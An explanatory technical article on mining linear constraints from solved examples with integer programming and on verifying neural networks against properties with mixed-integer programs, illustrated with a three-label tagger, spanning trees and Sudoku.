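# Mining constraints from data with integer linear programming and verifying learned models against them

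## What is mined and what is verified

An integer linear program (ILP) is an optimisation problem in which whole-number unknowns are chosen to maximise or minimise a linear expression, subject to linear equalities and inequalities. If some of the unknowns may also take fractional values, the problem is a mixed-integer program (MIP). Machine learning uses these programs in two areas that are seldom combined. In prediction, an ILP can force a model's output to satisfy rules, and an algorithm can mine those rules from data when nobody has written them down. In neural network verification, a MIP can prove that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a region, including untested ones. With both methods, a practitioner can mine a rule from data and then check a model against it.

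### Scores, answers and the integer program

Many prediction tasks have an answer with several linked parts. A parser has to identify which words in a sentence depend on which others, and a photo tagger has to select a set of labels. Pauk and Pacheco (2025), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, call such tasks structured prediction. The model usually gives each possible part a score, and the list of these scores is the score vector w. An answer y is a list of the same length, with a 1 for each part it includes and a 0 for each part it leaves out. The total score w·y is the sum of the scores of the included parts.

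With no rules at all, the best answer simply includes every part whose score is positive. Rules between the parts make the problem harder. Meng and Chang (2021), in *An Integer Linear Programming Framework for Mining Constraints from Data*, write it in the usual form:

maximise w·y subject to Ay ≤ b, with every entry of y a whole number.

Each row of the matrix A, together with the matching entry of b, is one linear inequality. The answers that satisfy all of these inequalities make up the feasible set. In parsing, for instance, y marks the chosen links between words, w holds the model's score for each link, and A and b restrict the chosen links to a tree. In most structured tasks, including parsing, w changes with each input but A and b stay the same, so many solved inputs provide evidence from which A and b can be mined.

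(A warning about the abbreviation. In the neighbouring literature on learning logical rules, ILP often stands for inductive logic programming, which is a different technique.)

### A tagger with three labels

Take a photo tagger with three labels, always in the order animal, dog, cat, so that 110 means "animal and dog, no cat". Dog requires animal, cat requires animal, and dog and cat exclude each other. Srikumar and Roth (2023), in *The Integer Linear Programming Inference Cookbook*, give recipes for turning logical rules into linear ones. Their inequality for "y₁ implies y₂" is −y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0, and "not both" becomes a sum of at most 1. The tagger's rules are therefore:

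dog − animal ≤ 0
cat − animal ≤ 0
dog + cat ≤ 1

Suppose the model's outputs for one photo are 0.4 for animal, 0.9 for dog and 0.7 for cat. Meng and Chang subtract 0.5 from such outputs, so a positive score means "include this label". This gives w = (−0.1, 0.4, 0.2).

| Answer | Allowed? | Rule it breaks | Score w·y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | none | 0 |
| 100 | yes | none | −0.1 |
| 110 | yes | none | 0.3 |
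| 101 | yes | none | 0.1 |
| 010 | no | dog requires animal | 0.4 |
| 001 | no | cat requires animal | 0.2 |
| 011 | no | all three | 0.6 |
| 111 | no | dog and cat exclude each other | 0.5 |

Four of the eight answers are feasible. If the tagger predicts each label independently, it returns 011, which means a dog and a cat but no animal. That answer has the highest score of the eight but breaks every rule. The decoder, which picks the highest-scoring feasible answer, returns 110 instead. It includes "animal" even though that lowers the score by 0.1, because the rules allow "dog", which adds 0.4, only when "animal" is also present.

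The single inequality dog + cat ≤ animal admits exactly the same four answers as the three inequalities. A mining algorithm can therefore be entirely right and still produce inequalities that look nothing like an expert's, so an evaluation should compare feasible sets. The choice of inequalities does affect speed. Srikumar and Roth timed a solver on synthetic problems written with many simple inequalities and again with fewer, denser ones. With 100 rules of the form "if all of these hold, all of those hold", the solver ran more than twice as fast on the denser version.

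### From hand-written rules to mined ones

ILP was first used in language processing to impose rules that people already knew. In *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*, Roth and Yih (2004) labelled the names in a sentence as people, places or organisations, and also labelled the relations between them, such as "lives in" or "kill". They trained a separate classifier for each task and wrote the constraints by hand, such as the rule that "lives in" must link a person to a place. An ILP then chose the best joint labelling.

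Roth and Yih tested this on 1,437 news sentences. Without the joint step, 5 to 25 per cent of the correctly labelled relations came with a wrongly labelled name, and the joint step reduced this to zero. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, also rose, from 48.2 to 56.2 on the "located in" relation but only from 89.3 to 90.2 on people's names. Neither classifier needed retraining, and Srikumar and Roth give this separation of learned scores from declared rules as one reason for the method's later popularity.

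The same arrangement is now used with large language models. Pauk and Pacheco had a language model label the moral attitudes in tweets by members of the US Congress. When the scores came from true/false questions, the unconstrained predictions broke one constraint 1,195 times and another 102 times. The ILP cannot return an answer that breaks a constraint, so it necessarily brought both counts to zero, and the change in accuracy is more informative. Micro-F1 for moral attitudes rose only from 0.498 to 0.517 with true/false questions, but from 0.457 to 0.530 with multiple-choice questions.

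*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its benchmark has answer options joined by AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR, and macro-F1 on the human-validated questions rose from 48.3 to 77.0. Not all of the gain comes from the integer program, because the method also has the language model judge each simple statement separately, without ever seeing a compound option.

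In all of these systems a person supplied the rules, but Meng and Chang mine them from data. They argue that writing constraints by hand is tedious and that some constraints are too obscure for people to spot. Their example is a set of Sudoku puzzles whose columns have all been shuffled in the same way. The puzzles still follow exact rules, but a human would struggle to recognise those rules. Each solved example given to the algorithm pairs a score vector with the best feasible answer under it, and the algorithm rules out every answer that would have scored higher. It outputs the mined constraints as linear equalities and inequalities.

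### Properties and counterexamples

A decoder repairs answers one at a time. It does not show whether the underlying network has learned the rule, and some networks run without a decoder. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020) considers the simplest case, a network with one output per class where one class is a subclass of another, and notes that it needs an extra post-processing step to rule out violations. Without that step, the network may well tag a photo "dog" but not "animal". A test set can reveal such violations, but finding none still leaves almost all possible inputs unexamined.

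Verification covers every input in a region at once. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines a property as a statement that if the input x belongs to a set X, then the output f(x) belongs to a set Y. For the tagger, X could be every image that differs from a given photo by at most some small amount in each pixel, and Y every output that includes "animal" whenever it includes "dog". A single counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output falls outside Y, refutes the property. Here, that would be a slightly altered photo tagged "dog" but not "animal". The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simpler example. It takes f(x) = x, with x within 0.1 of 1, and the property that the output is at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample.

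Someone has to supply the properties that a verifier checks, just as with constraints. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's oldest benchmark, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Other properties are generic, such as the requirement that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. Mined constraints are another source of properties, but a riskier one, because a verifier takes the property as given and can prove that a network obeys a rule even if the rule is wrong.

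### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. But soundness is essential, because a proof from an unsound verifier gives little assurance that the property holds.

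Authors define soundness and completeness slightly differently. For Liu and colleagues, a sound verifier may still report a violation where there is none, and that mistake counts against its completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs. A reader comparing tools should therefore check what "violated" means in each. It is safest to run the network on the reported counterexample and look at the output.

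Soundness and completeness describe a verification algorithm under ideal conditions. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that bugs in the code can make a verifier unsound even when its design is sound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) observes that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only a fraction of its queries.

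### ReLU and relaxation

The networks in this literature mostly alternate weighted sums with the ReLU, a function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) classifies ReLU neurons by the range their input can take within the region under study. A neuron whose input stays between 0.5 and 2 is active and passes its input on unchanged. One whose input stays between −3 and −1 is inactive and always outputs zero. If the input can run from −1 to 2, the neuron is unstable, and no single straight line describes it. Unstable neurons make verification difficult. Once every neuron is on a known side of zero, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, but twenty unstable neurons allow up to 2²⁰ combinations of sides, a little over a million.

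A relaxation avoids going through the combinations by solving an easier problem. This problem allows everything the original allows and more, so its minimum is never above the true minimum. Suppose the tagger has to minimise 1.5·animal − dog − cat. Over the four feasible answers, this expression equals 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the true minimum is 0. Now let each label take any value from 0 to 1. Setting all three labels to one half satisfies the three original inequalities and gives −0.25. This is a valid but loose lower bound, and it comes from an assignment that has no meaning as a set of labels. With the single inequality dog + cat ≤ animal, that assignment is no longer allowed and the relaxed minimum is exactly 0.

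Verifiers relax the unstable neurons in a similar way. They then minimize a safety margin over the region, where a positive margin means that the property holds. If the relaxed minimum is above zero, the true minimum is too, which proves the property. A relaxed minimum below zero is inconclusive, because the point that attains it may not correspond to any real input.

### Three jobs for integer programming

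Integer programming has three separate uses in this subject, which are easy to confuse because the papers use the same few abbreviations throughout.

One use of integer linear programming (ILP) is as a notation for mined constraints, which are written as linear inequalities over whole numbers. This use involves no optimisation, and Meng and Chang stress that their algorithm solves no ILP while it mines.

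Another job is decoding, where the scores are known and a solver looks for the best feasible answer y. It need not be an ILP solver. For the three-label tagger, a loop over four answers is enough, and Srikumar and Roth warn against using a general solver to choose one label out of n when picking the highest score gives the same result. Larger structures take longer to decode. In Meng and Chang's experiment with spanning trees on seven nodes, decoding with mined constraints took between 3.8 and 7.9 seconds per graph on average, while a plain neural network took half a millisecond but rarely produced a tree.

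When verifying a network, the unknowns are the input and the neuron values it produces, and the network's weights are constants in the constraints. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) describes the usual formulation for a classifier. The objective is to minimize the margin between the correct class and a competitor over a region of inputs. A minimum above zero proves that no input in the region can make that competitor win. This is a mixed-integer program because the inputs and neuron values are continuous, while the conventional encoding uses one 0-or-1 variable for each unstable neuron.

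Bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer from the input region to the output, is an alternative to MIP only for this checking job. It cannot choose the best label set for a photo, and it plays no part in writing or mining rules. Even in checking, the two are often combined. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes verifiers that first run a sound but incomplete method to reduce the number of integer variables in the exact model. When the bounds alone are too loose to prove a property, current tools split the problem into cases and bound each one. This procedure, called branch and bound, restores completeness, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026). ILP solvers use a procedure of the same name for decoding, so a paper that mentions branch and bound could be about either job.

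### The order of work

The practical order is to mine the constraints, test whether they are true, state them as properties, and only then check the model. People will be tempted to skip the test. If every photo in the tagger's training data shows a single pet, mining may well return the rule "dog and cat exclude each other". The rule fits every training example but fails on a photo of a dog and a cat together. A practitioner who skips the test could then certify the tagger with a valid proof that it never reports both animals, even though that behavior is a defect.

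## Mining inequality constraints from solved examples

If a solved example gives 110 as the best feasible answer under some score vector, every answer with a higher score must be infeasible. Meng and Chang build their mining method on this inference. The method requires no knowledge of trees or hierarchies. It is related to inverse optimisation because it infers constraints from answers, the reverse of the usual optimisation.

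### One inequality per example

Let w be the score vector of a solved example and y* its answer. Every feasible answer y then satisfies

w·y ≤ w·y*.

Since w and y* are both known, this inequality is linear in y and has the same form as a row of Ay ≤ b, with the scores w as the row of A and w·y* as the entry of b. Meng and Chang add one such inequality for each example, and the answers that satisfy all of them form the outer set. Before any examples are added, the outer set contains every answer that prior knowledge allows, which for the tagger means all eight lists of zeros and ones. Each example then shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged, but with exact data it never removes a feasible answer.

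Mining therefore doesn't require solving an ILP. For each example, the algorithm computes one number, w·y*, and stores it next to w. With 10,000 examples of 21 entries each, this takes 210,000 multiplications. The best answers must be found beforehand, but a human annotator or a fast special-purpose algorithm can do that. An integer program is solved only when a decoder searches the outer set for the best answer to a new score vector.

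The inner set is meant to lie inside the true feasible set. Every observed solution is feasible, so Meng and Chang take the convex hull of these solutions, meaning all their weighted averages. When solutions consist of zeros and ones, the hull contains no unobserved solution, because each solution is a corner of a cube and no corner is an average of other corners. The inner set is then a list of the distinct solutions seen so far. With general whole numbers, the hull can contain new solutions. If 0 and 2 are both feasible, 1 lies between them, and including it is safe only if linear constraints define the feasible set.

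Decoding over the inner set is easy. A linear score always reaches its maximum at a corner of the hull, so the decoder scores each observed answer and returns the best. It can never return an answer that is missing from the training data. Research on solving known integer programs faster has met the same limit. *Solving Linear and Integer Programs Faster Using Data* (2026) notes that an earlier method by Bertsimas and Stellato considers only integer assignments seen in training. The newer method learns a reformulation that can also recover unseen optimal answers, but it starts from a program whose constraints are already known.

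### The three-label tagger

The tagger's feasible answers are 000, 100, 110 and 101, where the digits stand for animal, dog and cat, in that order. Suppose the mining algorithm receives three solved examples instead of this list.

| Scores | Best feasible answer | Mined inequality | Newly excluded | Outer set | Inner set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3, −2) | 110 | −animal + 3·dog − 2·cat ≤ 2 | 010 | 7 | 1 |
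| (−1, −2, 3) | 101 | −animal − 2·dog + 3·cat ≤ 2 | 001 | 6 | 2 |
| (1, 2, 1.5) | 110 | animal + 2·dog + 1.5·cat ≤ 3 | 011, 111 | 4 | 2 |

Under the scores (−1, 3, −2), the recorded answer 110 totals 2, while 010, a dog without an animal, would total 3. Since 010 was not the recorded answer, it must be infeasible. No other answer totals more than 2, so the outer set shrinks from eight answers to seven. The scores (−1, −2, 3) exclude 001 in the same way. Under the scores (1, 2, 1.5), the recorded answer 110 totals 3, while 111 would total 4.5 and 011 would total 3.5, so this example excludes both. The outer set is now exactly the feasible set.

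None of the mined inequalities resembles "dog requires animal", but together they rule out the same lists of zeros and ones. The inner set still has only two answers because the last example repeated 110. Adding 000 and 100 would require examples in which those answers are best, such as a photo whose three scores are all negative.

### Why the same examples cannot exclude more

Without a further assumption, no algorithm can use the same examples to safely exclude more answers than the mined inequalities do. If an answer z satisfies every mined inequality, the true feasible set could consist of the observed solutions plus z, because linear inequalities can describe any set of lists of zeros and ones. In every example z scores no higher than the recorded answer, so the recorded answer would still be optimal. The examples would look the same whether or not z was feasible.

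By the same argument, any set that contains all the observed solutions and stays within the outer set fits the examples equally well. After two examples, the tagger has two observed solutions and four undecided answers, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible feasible sets. After three examples, only 000 and 100 are undecided, so four possible sets remain. In one of them, every photo must show a dog or a cat. The outer set is exact at this point, but confirming that requires already knowing the rules.

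If every example is known to have a single best answer, the algorithm can also exclude answers that tie with the recorded one. This doesn't help with the tagger, where no ties occur. A stronger assumption is that all feasible answers satisfy some equality. For example, every spanning tree on seven nodes has six edges.

Economists used the same pair of sets much earlier. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, Varian (1984) showed how to test whether a firm's recorded choices are consistent with profit maximisation, and how to estimate its technology from them. Prices correspond to w and production plans to y. The firm's chosen plans give an inner bound on what it could have produced. The outer bound excludes any plan that would have earned more than the one chosen at some period's prices, since a profit-maximising firm would have chosen that plan if it could.

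Varian's consistency test applies directly to mining. For every ordered pair of examples A and B, it checks that A's recorded answer does not score higher than B's under B's scores. If it does, at least one of the two examples is wrong, because both answers are supposed to be feasible. With 10,000 examples this takes about 100 million comparisons of short lists, which is little work for a computer. The test is worth running before any mining, because mining only shrinks the outer set, so one bad example can permanently remove a true answer.

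The two sets can also be used to check individual predictions. The true optimum always lies between the best score over the inner set and the best score over the outer set. If the two scores are equal, the answer from the inner set is feasible and no feasible answer scores higher. After three examples, the scores (−0.1, 0.4, 0.2) give 110 with a total of 0.3 from both sets, so 110 must be correct. With the scores (−1, −1, −1), the outer set gives 000 with a total of 0, but the best total from the inner set is −2. The totals differ because the examples do not settle whether 000 is allowed. Meng and Chang use this gap to estimate how tight the two sets are.

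The gap can also guide the collection of new examples. *ORACLE* (2025), a method for exploring near-optimal designs of energy systems, takes a point from its outer approximation and finds the nearest feasible point. It uses the result to enlarge the inner approximation and, where possible, to cut the outer one. This requires a solver for the true problem, so a practitioner who has only a fixed set of past examples can't use it.

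### Recovering spanning trees

Meng and Chang tested the method on finding minimum spanning trees, a problem with a much larger feasible set. A spanning tree connects all the nodes of a graph without forming a cycle. Each graph had seven nodes and 21 possible edges, so an answer is a list of 21 zeros and ones showing which edges are in the tree. Each edge received a random length between −1 and 1, and the correct answer was the tree with the smallest total length. Negating the lengths turns this into the usual maximisation. They generated 20,000 training graphs and 500 test graphs, discarding any with repeated lengths so that each graph had a single best tree.

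The experiment compared four methods. Inner decodes over the inner set, and Outer decodes over the outer set. Outer+EQ adds the mined equality that every answer has six edges. The baseline is a small neural network with 50 units per hidden layer, which predicts the edges directly from the lengths. An answer counts as an exact match only if all 21 entries are right.

| Method | Exact match, 10,000 examples | Answers that are trees | Exact match, 20,000 examples | Answers that are trees |
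|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 6.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% | 13.4% |
| Inner | 41.6% | 100% | 69.2% | 100% |
| Outer | 71.1% | 71.1% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Outer+EQ | 72.9% | 72.9% | 91.8% | 91.8% |

The network fails at combining edges. With 10,000 examples it got 89.3 per cent of individual edges right, although an answer with no edges would get 71 per cent. If its errors on the 21 edges were independent, about 9 per cent of its answers would be entirely correct, which is close to the 6.9 per cent measured. The network is very small and had no decoder, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger networks, but it does show that a model can get most edges right and still produce almost no valid answers.

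Inner always returns a tree because it chooses from the trees in its training data, but it returns the wrong one whenever the best tree is not among them. Its exact-match rate is therefore the share of test graphs whose best tree appeared in training. Outer never excludes a tree, so any tree it returns must be the best one, which is why its two columns are identical. All of its errors are answers that are not trees. Anyone who could recognise a tree would spot these errors immediately, but a practitioner who is still mining the rule has no such test. Comparing Outer's score with Inner's is a partial substitute.

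Adding the equality cannot make Outer worse. All trees satisfy it, so whenever Outer finds the best tree, Outer+EQ does too. The equality adds 1.8 points with 10,000 examples and 4.6 points with 20,000.

Mining takes little computation, but decoding takes 3.8 to 7.9 seconds per graph. The solver has to satisfy one inequality per training example, and nearly all of them involve all 21 edges. Meng and Chang report that decoding time grows little as examples are added, even though the number of inequalities grows in proportion. Mined inequalities can also make a loose relaxation, which gives the solver poor bounds. In the tagger example, the minimum of 1.5·animal − dog − cat over the feasible answers is 0. The relaxed minimum is −0.25 with the three hand-written rules and −1.75 with the three mined inequalities, which is hardly better than the −2 with no rules.

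A problem this small can be decoded without the solver. There are only 54,264 ways to choose six of the 21 edges, so a program can test each set against the mined inequalities once, list the sets that satisfy them, and then decode every new graph by scoring the sets on that list. As nodes are added, the number of candidates soon becomes too large for this.

### How quickly the two sets converge

Meng and Chang derive the expected size of each set after k independent examples. Let M be the number of feasible answers. For a feasible answer i, let pᵢ be the probability that i comes out best under a random score vector. Each example misses it with probability 1 − pᵢ, so k examples all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of feasible answers that have not yet appeared:

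expected inner size = M − Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, summed over the feasible answers.

For an infeasible answer j, let pⱼ be the probability that j scores higher than every feasible answer. An example with such scores excludes j, and any other example leaves it in place. The answer therefore survives k examples with probability (1 − pⱼ)ᵏ:

expected outer size = M + Σ (1 − pⱼ)ᵏ, summed over the infeasible answers.

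(In the proof, Meng and Chang describe pⱼ as the probability that an example fails to exclude j. That must be a slip, because the formula needs the probability that the example does exclude it.)

Seven nodes have 7⁵ = 16,807 spanning trees. If each is equally likely to be the shortest, the inner set should cover a share of 1 − (1 − 1/16,807)ᵏ after k examples. This is 44.8 per cent (about 7,500 trees) after 10,000 examples and 69.6 per cent (about 11,700 trees) after 20,000. Inner's exact-match rates on the test graphs were 41.6 and 69.2 per cent. The second rate is 0.4 points below the prediction. The first is 3.2 points below, which chance could explain, since 500 test graphs give a standard error of about 2.2 points.

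Spanning trees are not all equally likely to be the shortest, though treating them as equally likely is a good approximation. The shortest tree can be found by adding edges from the shortest upwards and skipping any that would close a cycle. With random lengths, this procedure produces a particular star, in which one node connects directly to all the others, once in 10,395 graphs, compared with once in 16,807 if all trees were equally likely. No other shape is more likely than a star. This unevenness would if anything raise Inner's test score slightly, because the trees most common in testing are also the most likely to have appeared in training.

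The corresponding prediction for the outer set is much less accurate. Meng and Chang set pⱼ to 1/(M + 1), which assumes that each infeasible answer is as likely to score best as any of the M trees. The six-edge equality leaves 37,457 infeasible answers, each containing a cycle. The formula predicts that about 20,700 of these will remain after 10,000 examples and 11,400 after 20,000. Meng and Chang report a gap between this prediction and the measured sizes, and attribute it to the assumption about pⱼ.

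A graph with four nodes is small enough to show the problem exactly. It has 16 spanning trees, of which four are stars and twelve are paths. Each star is the shortest tree with probability 1/15 and each path with probability 11/180, both within 7 per cent of the assumed 1/16. The infeasible answers with three edges are the four triangles. A triangle is shorter than every tree only if its edges are the three shortest of the six, which has probability 1/20, whereas the formula uses 1/17. Equal probabilities are a fair guess for the trees because they resemble one another closely, but there is no similar reason to treat the infeasible answers like trees.

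The mismatch is far worse without the equality. An answer with no edges has a total length of 0, so a graph rules it out only if its shortest tree has a positive total length. Such graphs are very rare when about half the lengths are negative. The answer with all 21 edges is ruled out by any graph in which the 15 edges outside the shortest tree have a negative total length, which happens much more often than once in 16,808 graphs.

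A large outer set can still give good predictions, because an infeasible answer causes an error only on a graph where it scores above every tree. Answers that often do so are excluded early, so those that remain tend to cause few errors. The error rate is also easy to monitor. Outer is wrong on a new example exactly when adding that example would shrink the outer set, so if one in ten new examples shrinks the set, Outer's error rate is about 10%.

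Both formulas suggest that the inequalities alone will not scale to much larger problems. If all the trees are equally likely, covering 99 per cent of the seven-node trees would take about 77,000 examples. There are 100 million spanning trees on ten nodes, so 20,000 examples could cover at most 0.02 per cent of them. If pⱼ is close to one in 100 million, as the symmetric assumption implies, those 20,000 examples would also leave nearly all the infeasible answers in the outer set.

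### When the scores come from a model

In the spanning-tree experiment, the scores were exact and the recorded answer was the best tree. In ordinary prediction, a model produces the scores, and the recorded answer is a label from the training data. The model's scores can be wrong, so the true label may not be the best feasible answer under them, and the plain inequality can then exclude correct answers.

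Suppose the training labels are 100, 110 and 101. For one photo of a cat, labelled 101, the tagger again outputs 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, so w = (−0.1, 0.4, 0.2). The label 101 scores 0.1, so the plain inequality is w·y ≤ 0.1. This inequality excludes 110, which scores 0.3, even though another photo in the same data has that label.

Meng and Chang want every training label to satisfy every inequality, so they add a slack ξᵢ to the right-hand side. The inequality for example i becomes w·y ≤ w·yᵢ + ξᵢ. Their printed formula, however, sets ξᵢ to the minimum of w·yⱼ − w·yᵢ over all training labels yⱼ. One of those labels is yᵢ itself, which gives a difference of zero, so the minimum is never positive and cannot loosen the inequality. In the cat example, the differences are −0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the minimum lowers the limit from 0.1 to −0.1. This rules out every answer except 100, including the photo's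 own label.

Taking the maximum instead does what Meng and Chang intend. The slack is then 0.2 and the limit rises to 0.3. All three training labels satisfy the inequality, which still excludes 010, 011 and 111. It also allows the infeasible answer 001, because 001 scores only 0.2.

Their results also suggest a misprint. When the base model fitted its training data perfectly, Outer performed exactly as well as the model alone. Using the maximum gives this result, as shown below, whereas using the minimum would have excluded most of the training labels. Anyone who reuses their published code should still check which of the two it computes.

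The corrected slack has a consequence that is easy to miss. Once the maximum is in place, the term w·yᵢ cancels and the inequality reads

w·y ≤ the highest score of any training label under w.

With slack, it no longer matters which label belongs to the photo. When the scores are exact, an excluded answer would have been chosen if it had been allowed, so its absence is evidence that it isn't allowed. With slack, we know only that the excluded answer scores higher than every label in the training data, and the scores come from a model that can be wrong. The inequality can therefore exclude a true answer that never occurs in training. If 110 were missing from the training labels above, the limit would be 0.1 and the inequality would exclude 110. The outer set would still contain the inner set, but it might not contain the whole feasible set.

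The method can still improve predictions considerably. Meng and Chang applied it to medical images with 96 hierarchical labels, using 10,000 training examples and 1,006 test examples. For the base model they report in detail, Outer raised exact match from 62.6 to 71.3 per cent and the share of feasible label sets from 73.8 to 89.7 per cent, while the accuracy of individual labels fell from 98.92 to 98.85 per cent. Inner reached 79.8 per cent exact match and produced only feasible label sets. This data favours Inner because every pair of labels that occurs together in the test data also does so in the training data. Inner's list would be a disadvantage on data with many unseen combinations.

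Outer can't rule out any answers when the model fits its training labels perfectly. A label has a positive score exactly when the model predicts it, so if all the predictions are right, the true answer includes every label with a positive score and no label with a negative one. The true answer therefore has the highest total score of all possible answers, feasible or not, and no answer can violate w·y ≤ w·y*. For a dog photo with outputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the label scores are (0.4, 0.3, −0.4). The true answer, 110, scores 0.7, and none of the other seven answers scores more than 0.4.

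Meng and Chang based their detailed results on their second-best base model because the best one made no mistakes on the training set. A practitioner could instead use cross-validation, training the model on part of the data and mining from its scores on the rest, where it will still make some mistakes.

Those mistakes determine which rules Outer can find. Outer can exclude 010 only if the data contains a photo for which the model scores "dog" above zero and "animal" below zero. If the model never makes this error in training, the mined constraints will not include the rule "dog requires animal". A decoder for the same model may seldom need the rule. The omission matters more for verification, because a slightly altered photo could still make the model break the rule, and verification would not check for it.

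## Mining equality constraints and rules that need extra variables

Inequality mining depends on the model's scores, so it misses any rule that the model never breaks in training. Meng and Chang mine equalities from the recorded answers alone. If every answer in the data satisfies the same linear equation, they add that equation to the mined constraints. This is how they found that every spanning tree on seven nodes has six edges.

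### The null space of the observed answers

A linear equality has the form a·y = c, where a is a list of coefficients and c is a number. For "animal = 1", a is (1, 0, 0) and c is 1. To find every such equality, Meng and Chang stack the observed answers as the rows of a matrix and add a column of ones. They then look for the lists (a, −c) that give zero when multiplied by each row. These lists form the null space of the matrix, which any linear algebra package can compute.

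They prove in Lemma 1 that this method finds every true linear equality. A true equality holds for all feasible answers, so it holds for all the observed ones and is therefore in the null space. The null space can also contain false equalities. For example, after a single example, it fixes every label at the value it had in that example.

The inequalities recovered the tagger's feasible set exactly from three solved examples. The answers to these examples were 110, 101 and 110, so the rows of the matrix are (1, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1). Two independent equalities hold on these rows, but neither holds for the tagger in general.

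| Observed answers | Independent equalities in the null space | Answers that satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 110 | animal = 1; dog + cat = 1 | 110, 101 |
| the same and 100 | animal = 1 | 100, 110, 101, 111 |
| the same and 100, 000 | none | all eight |

Adding the answer 100 removes "dog + cat = 1", and adding 000 removes "animal = 1". The null space ends up empty, which is correct because the tagger's rules are all inequalities.

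Until 100 and 000 appear in the data, the false equalities exclude them and leave only 110 and 101, although the inequalities allow all four feasible answers. Suppose a photo of an empty beach has the scores (−0.4, −0.3, −0.4). The right answer is 000, but the decoder has to choose between 110, which scores −0.7, and 101, which scores −0.8, so it tags the beach "animal" and "dog". Meng and Chang write that the outer set still contains every feasible answer after they add the equalities, but this holds only if the mined equalities are true.

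With exact data, mined inequalities start by allowing everything and gradually exclude infeasible answers, while mined equalities start by allowing almost nothing and loosen as new answers contradict them. A model that combines the two on limited data may therefore allow infeasible answers and exclude feasible ones. Only the answers already observed are certain to be allowed.

With d variables and r independent true equalities, removing every false equality takes at least d − r + 1 different answers. Each new answer removes at most one independent equality, and a repeated answer removes none. For the tagger, the minimum is 3 − 0 + 1 = 4, which is all of its feasible answers. For the spanning trees, it is 21, far fewer than the 10,000 examples in the smaller training set.

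The mined equalities may also be hard to read. Any linear combination of equalities is another equality, so for the first row of the table, software could return "animal + dog + cat = 2" and "animal − dog − cat = 0" instead of the equivalent but simpler "animal = 1" and "dog + cat = 1".

In program verification, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues use the same computation in *A Data Driven Approach for Algebraic Loop Invariants* to look for equations that hold every time a program reaches the start of a loop. In their example, x and y start at 0, and each pass through the loop adds 1 to y and then adds the new y to x. They record the values of x and y and add columns for x², y² and xy to the matrix. After the first two states, (0, 0) and (1, 1), the null space contains four independent equations, including x = y. An automatic prover rejects these equations and returns the counterexample x = 3, y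 = 2. Adding that state and the next two leaves one equation, 2x = y + y², which the prover confirms.

The null space contained the true equation from the start, as the sum of x = y and x = y², and the counterexamples removed the false equations. Sharma and colleagues can generate counterexamples because they have the program. Someone mining rules from labelled photos has no comparable source of counterexamples, so a false equality remains until a photo happens to contradict it.

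### Learning Sudoku from solved grids

Sudoku suits this method because all of its rules are equalities. Meng and Chang describe a completed grid with 729 variables, one for each combination of row, column and digit. A variable is 1 if that digit is in that cell and 0 otherwise. Each cell holds exactly one digit, and each digit appears exactly once in every row, column and 3×3 box. These rules give four groups of 81 equations, or 324 equations. About 6.67 × 10²¹ assignments of zeros and ones satisfy all of them, one for each valid grid.

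The score vector contains a 1 for each digit given in the puzzle and a 0 everywhere else, so grids that keep all the given digits score highest. With these scores the mined inequalities are useless, and only the equalities rule out invalid grids. For example, a puzzle with 36 given digits yields the inequality that 36 particular variables add up to at most 36, which is true of any zeros and ones.

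The 9,000 training puzzles and 1,000 test puzzles come from *SATNet* (2019), which introduced a neural network layer of the same name that learns logical relations between variables. The layer looks for values that satisfy as many weighted logical clauses as possible, using a smooth relaxation of the problem so that gradient descent can adjust the weights. The comparison also includes two convolutional networks, which treat the puzzle as a small image. One of them, ConvNetMask, receives an extra input that marks the empty cells.

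| Method | Plain, training | Plain, test | Permuted, training | Permuted, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 72.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNetMask | 91.4% | 15.1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| SATNet | 99.8% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Outer+EQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Meng and Chang label these figures "entry-level accuracy", but they took the first three rows from *SATNet*, which counts a puzzle as correct only if the whole board is right. Mining the equalities took 5.2 seconds, compared with 636 seconds to train the ConvNet. Solving a puzzle took 1.2 seconds with the integer program and half a millisecond with the network.

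In the permuted version, the positions of the variables are shuffled in the same way for every puzzle. For equality mining, this only reorders the matrix's columns, so the null space has the same coefficients in the new order, and each equation still links the same variables. The convolutional networks use filters that cover 3×3 patches, so they rely on related cells being close together, and shuffling scatters those cells.

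### What "dimension 249" means

Meng and Chang first confirm that the mined equations imply every Sudoku rule. They then report that the true and mined systems both have "dimension 249", meaning the number of independent equations, not the dimension of the solution space. This is fewer than the 324 Sudoku equations because some of them follow from others.

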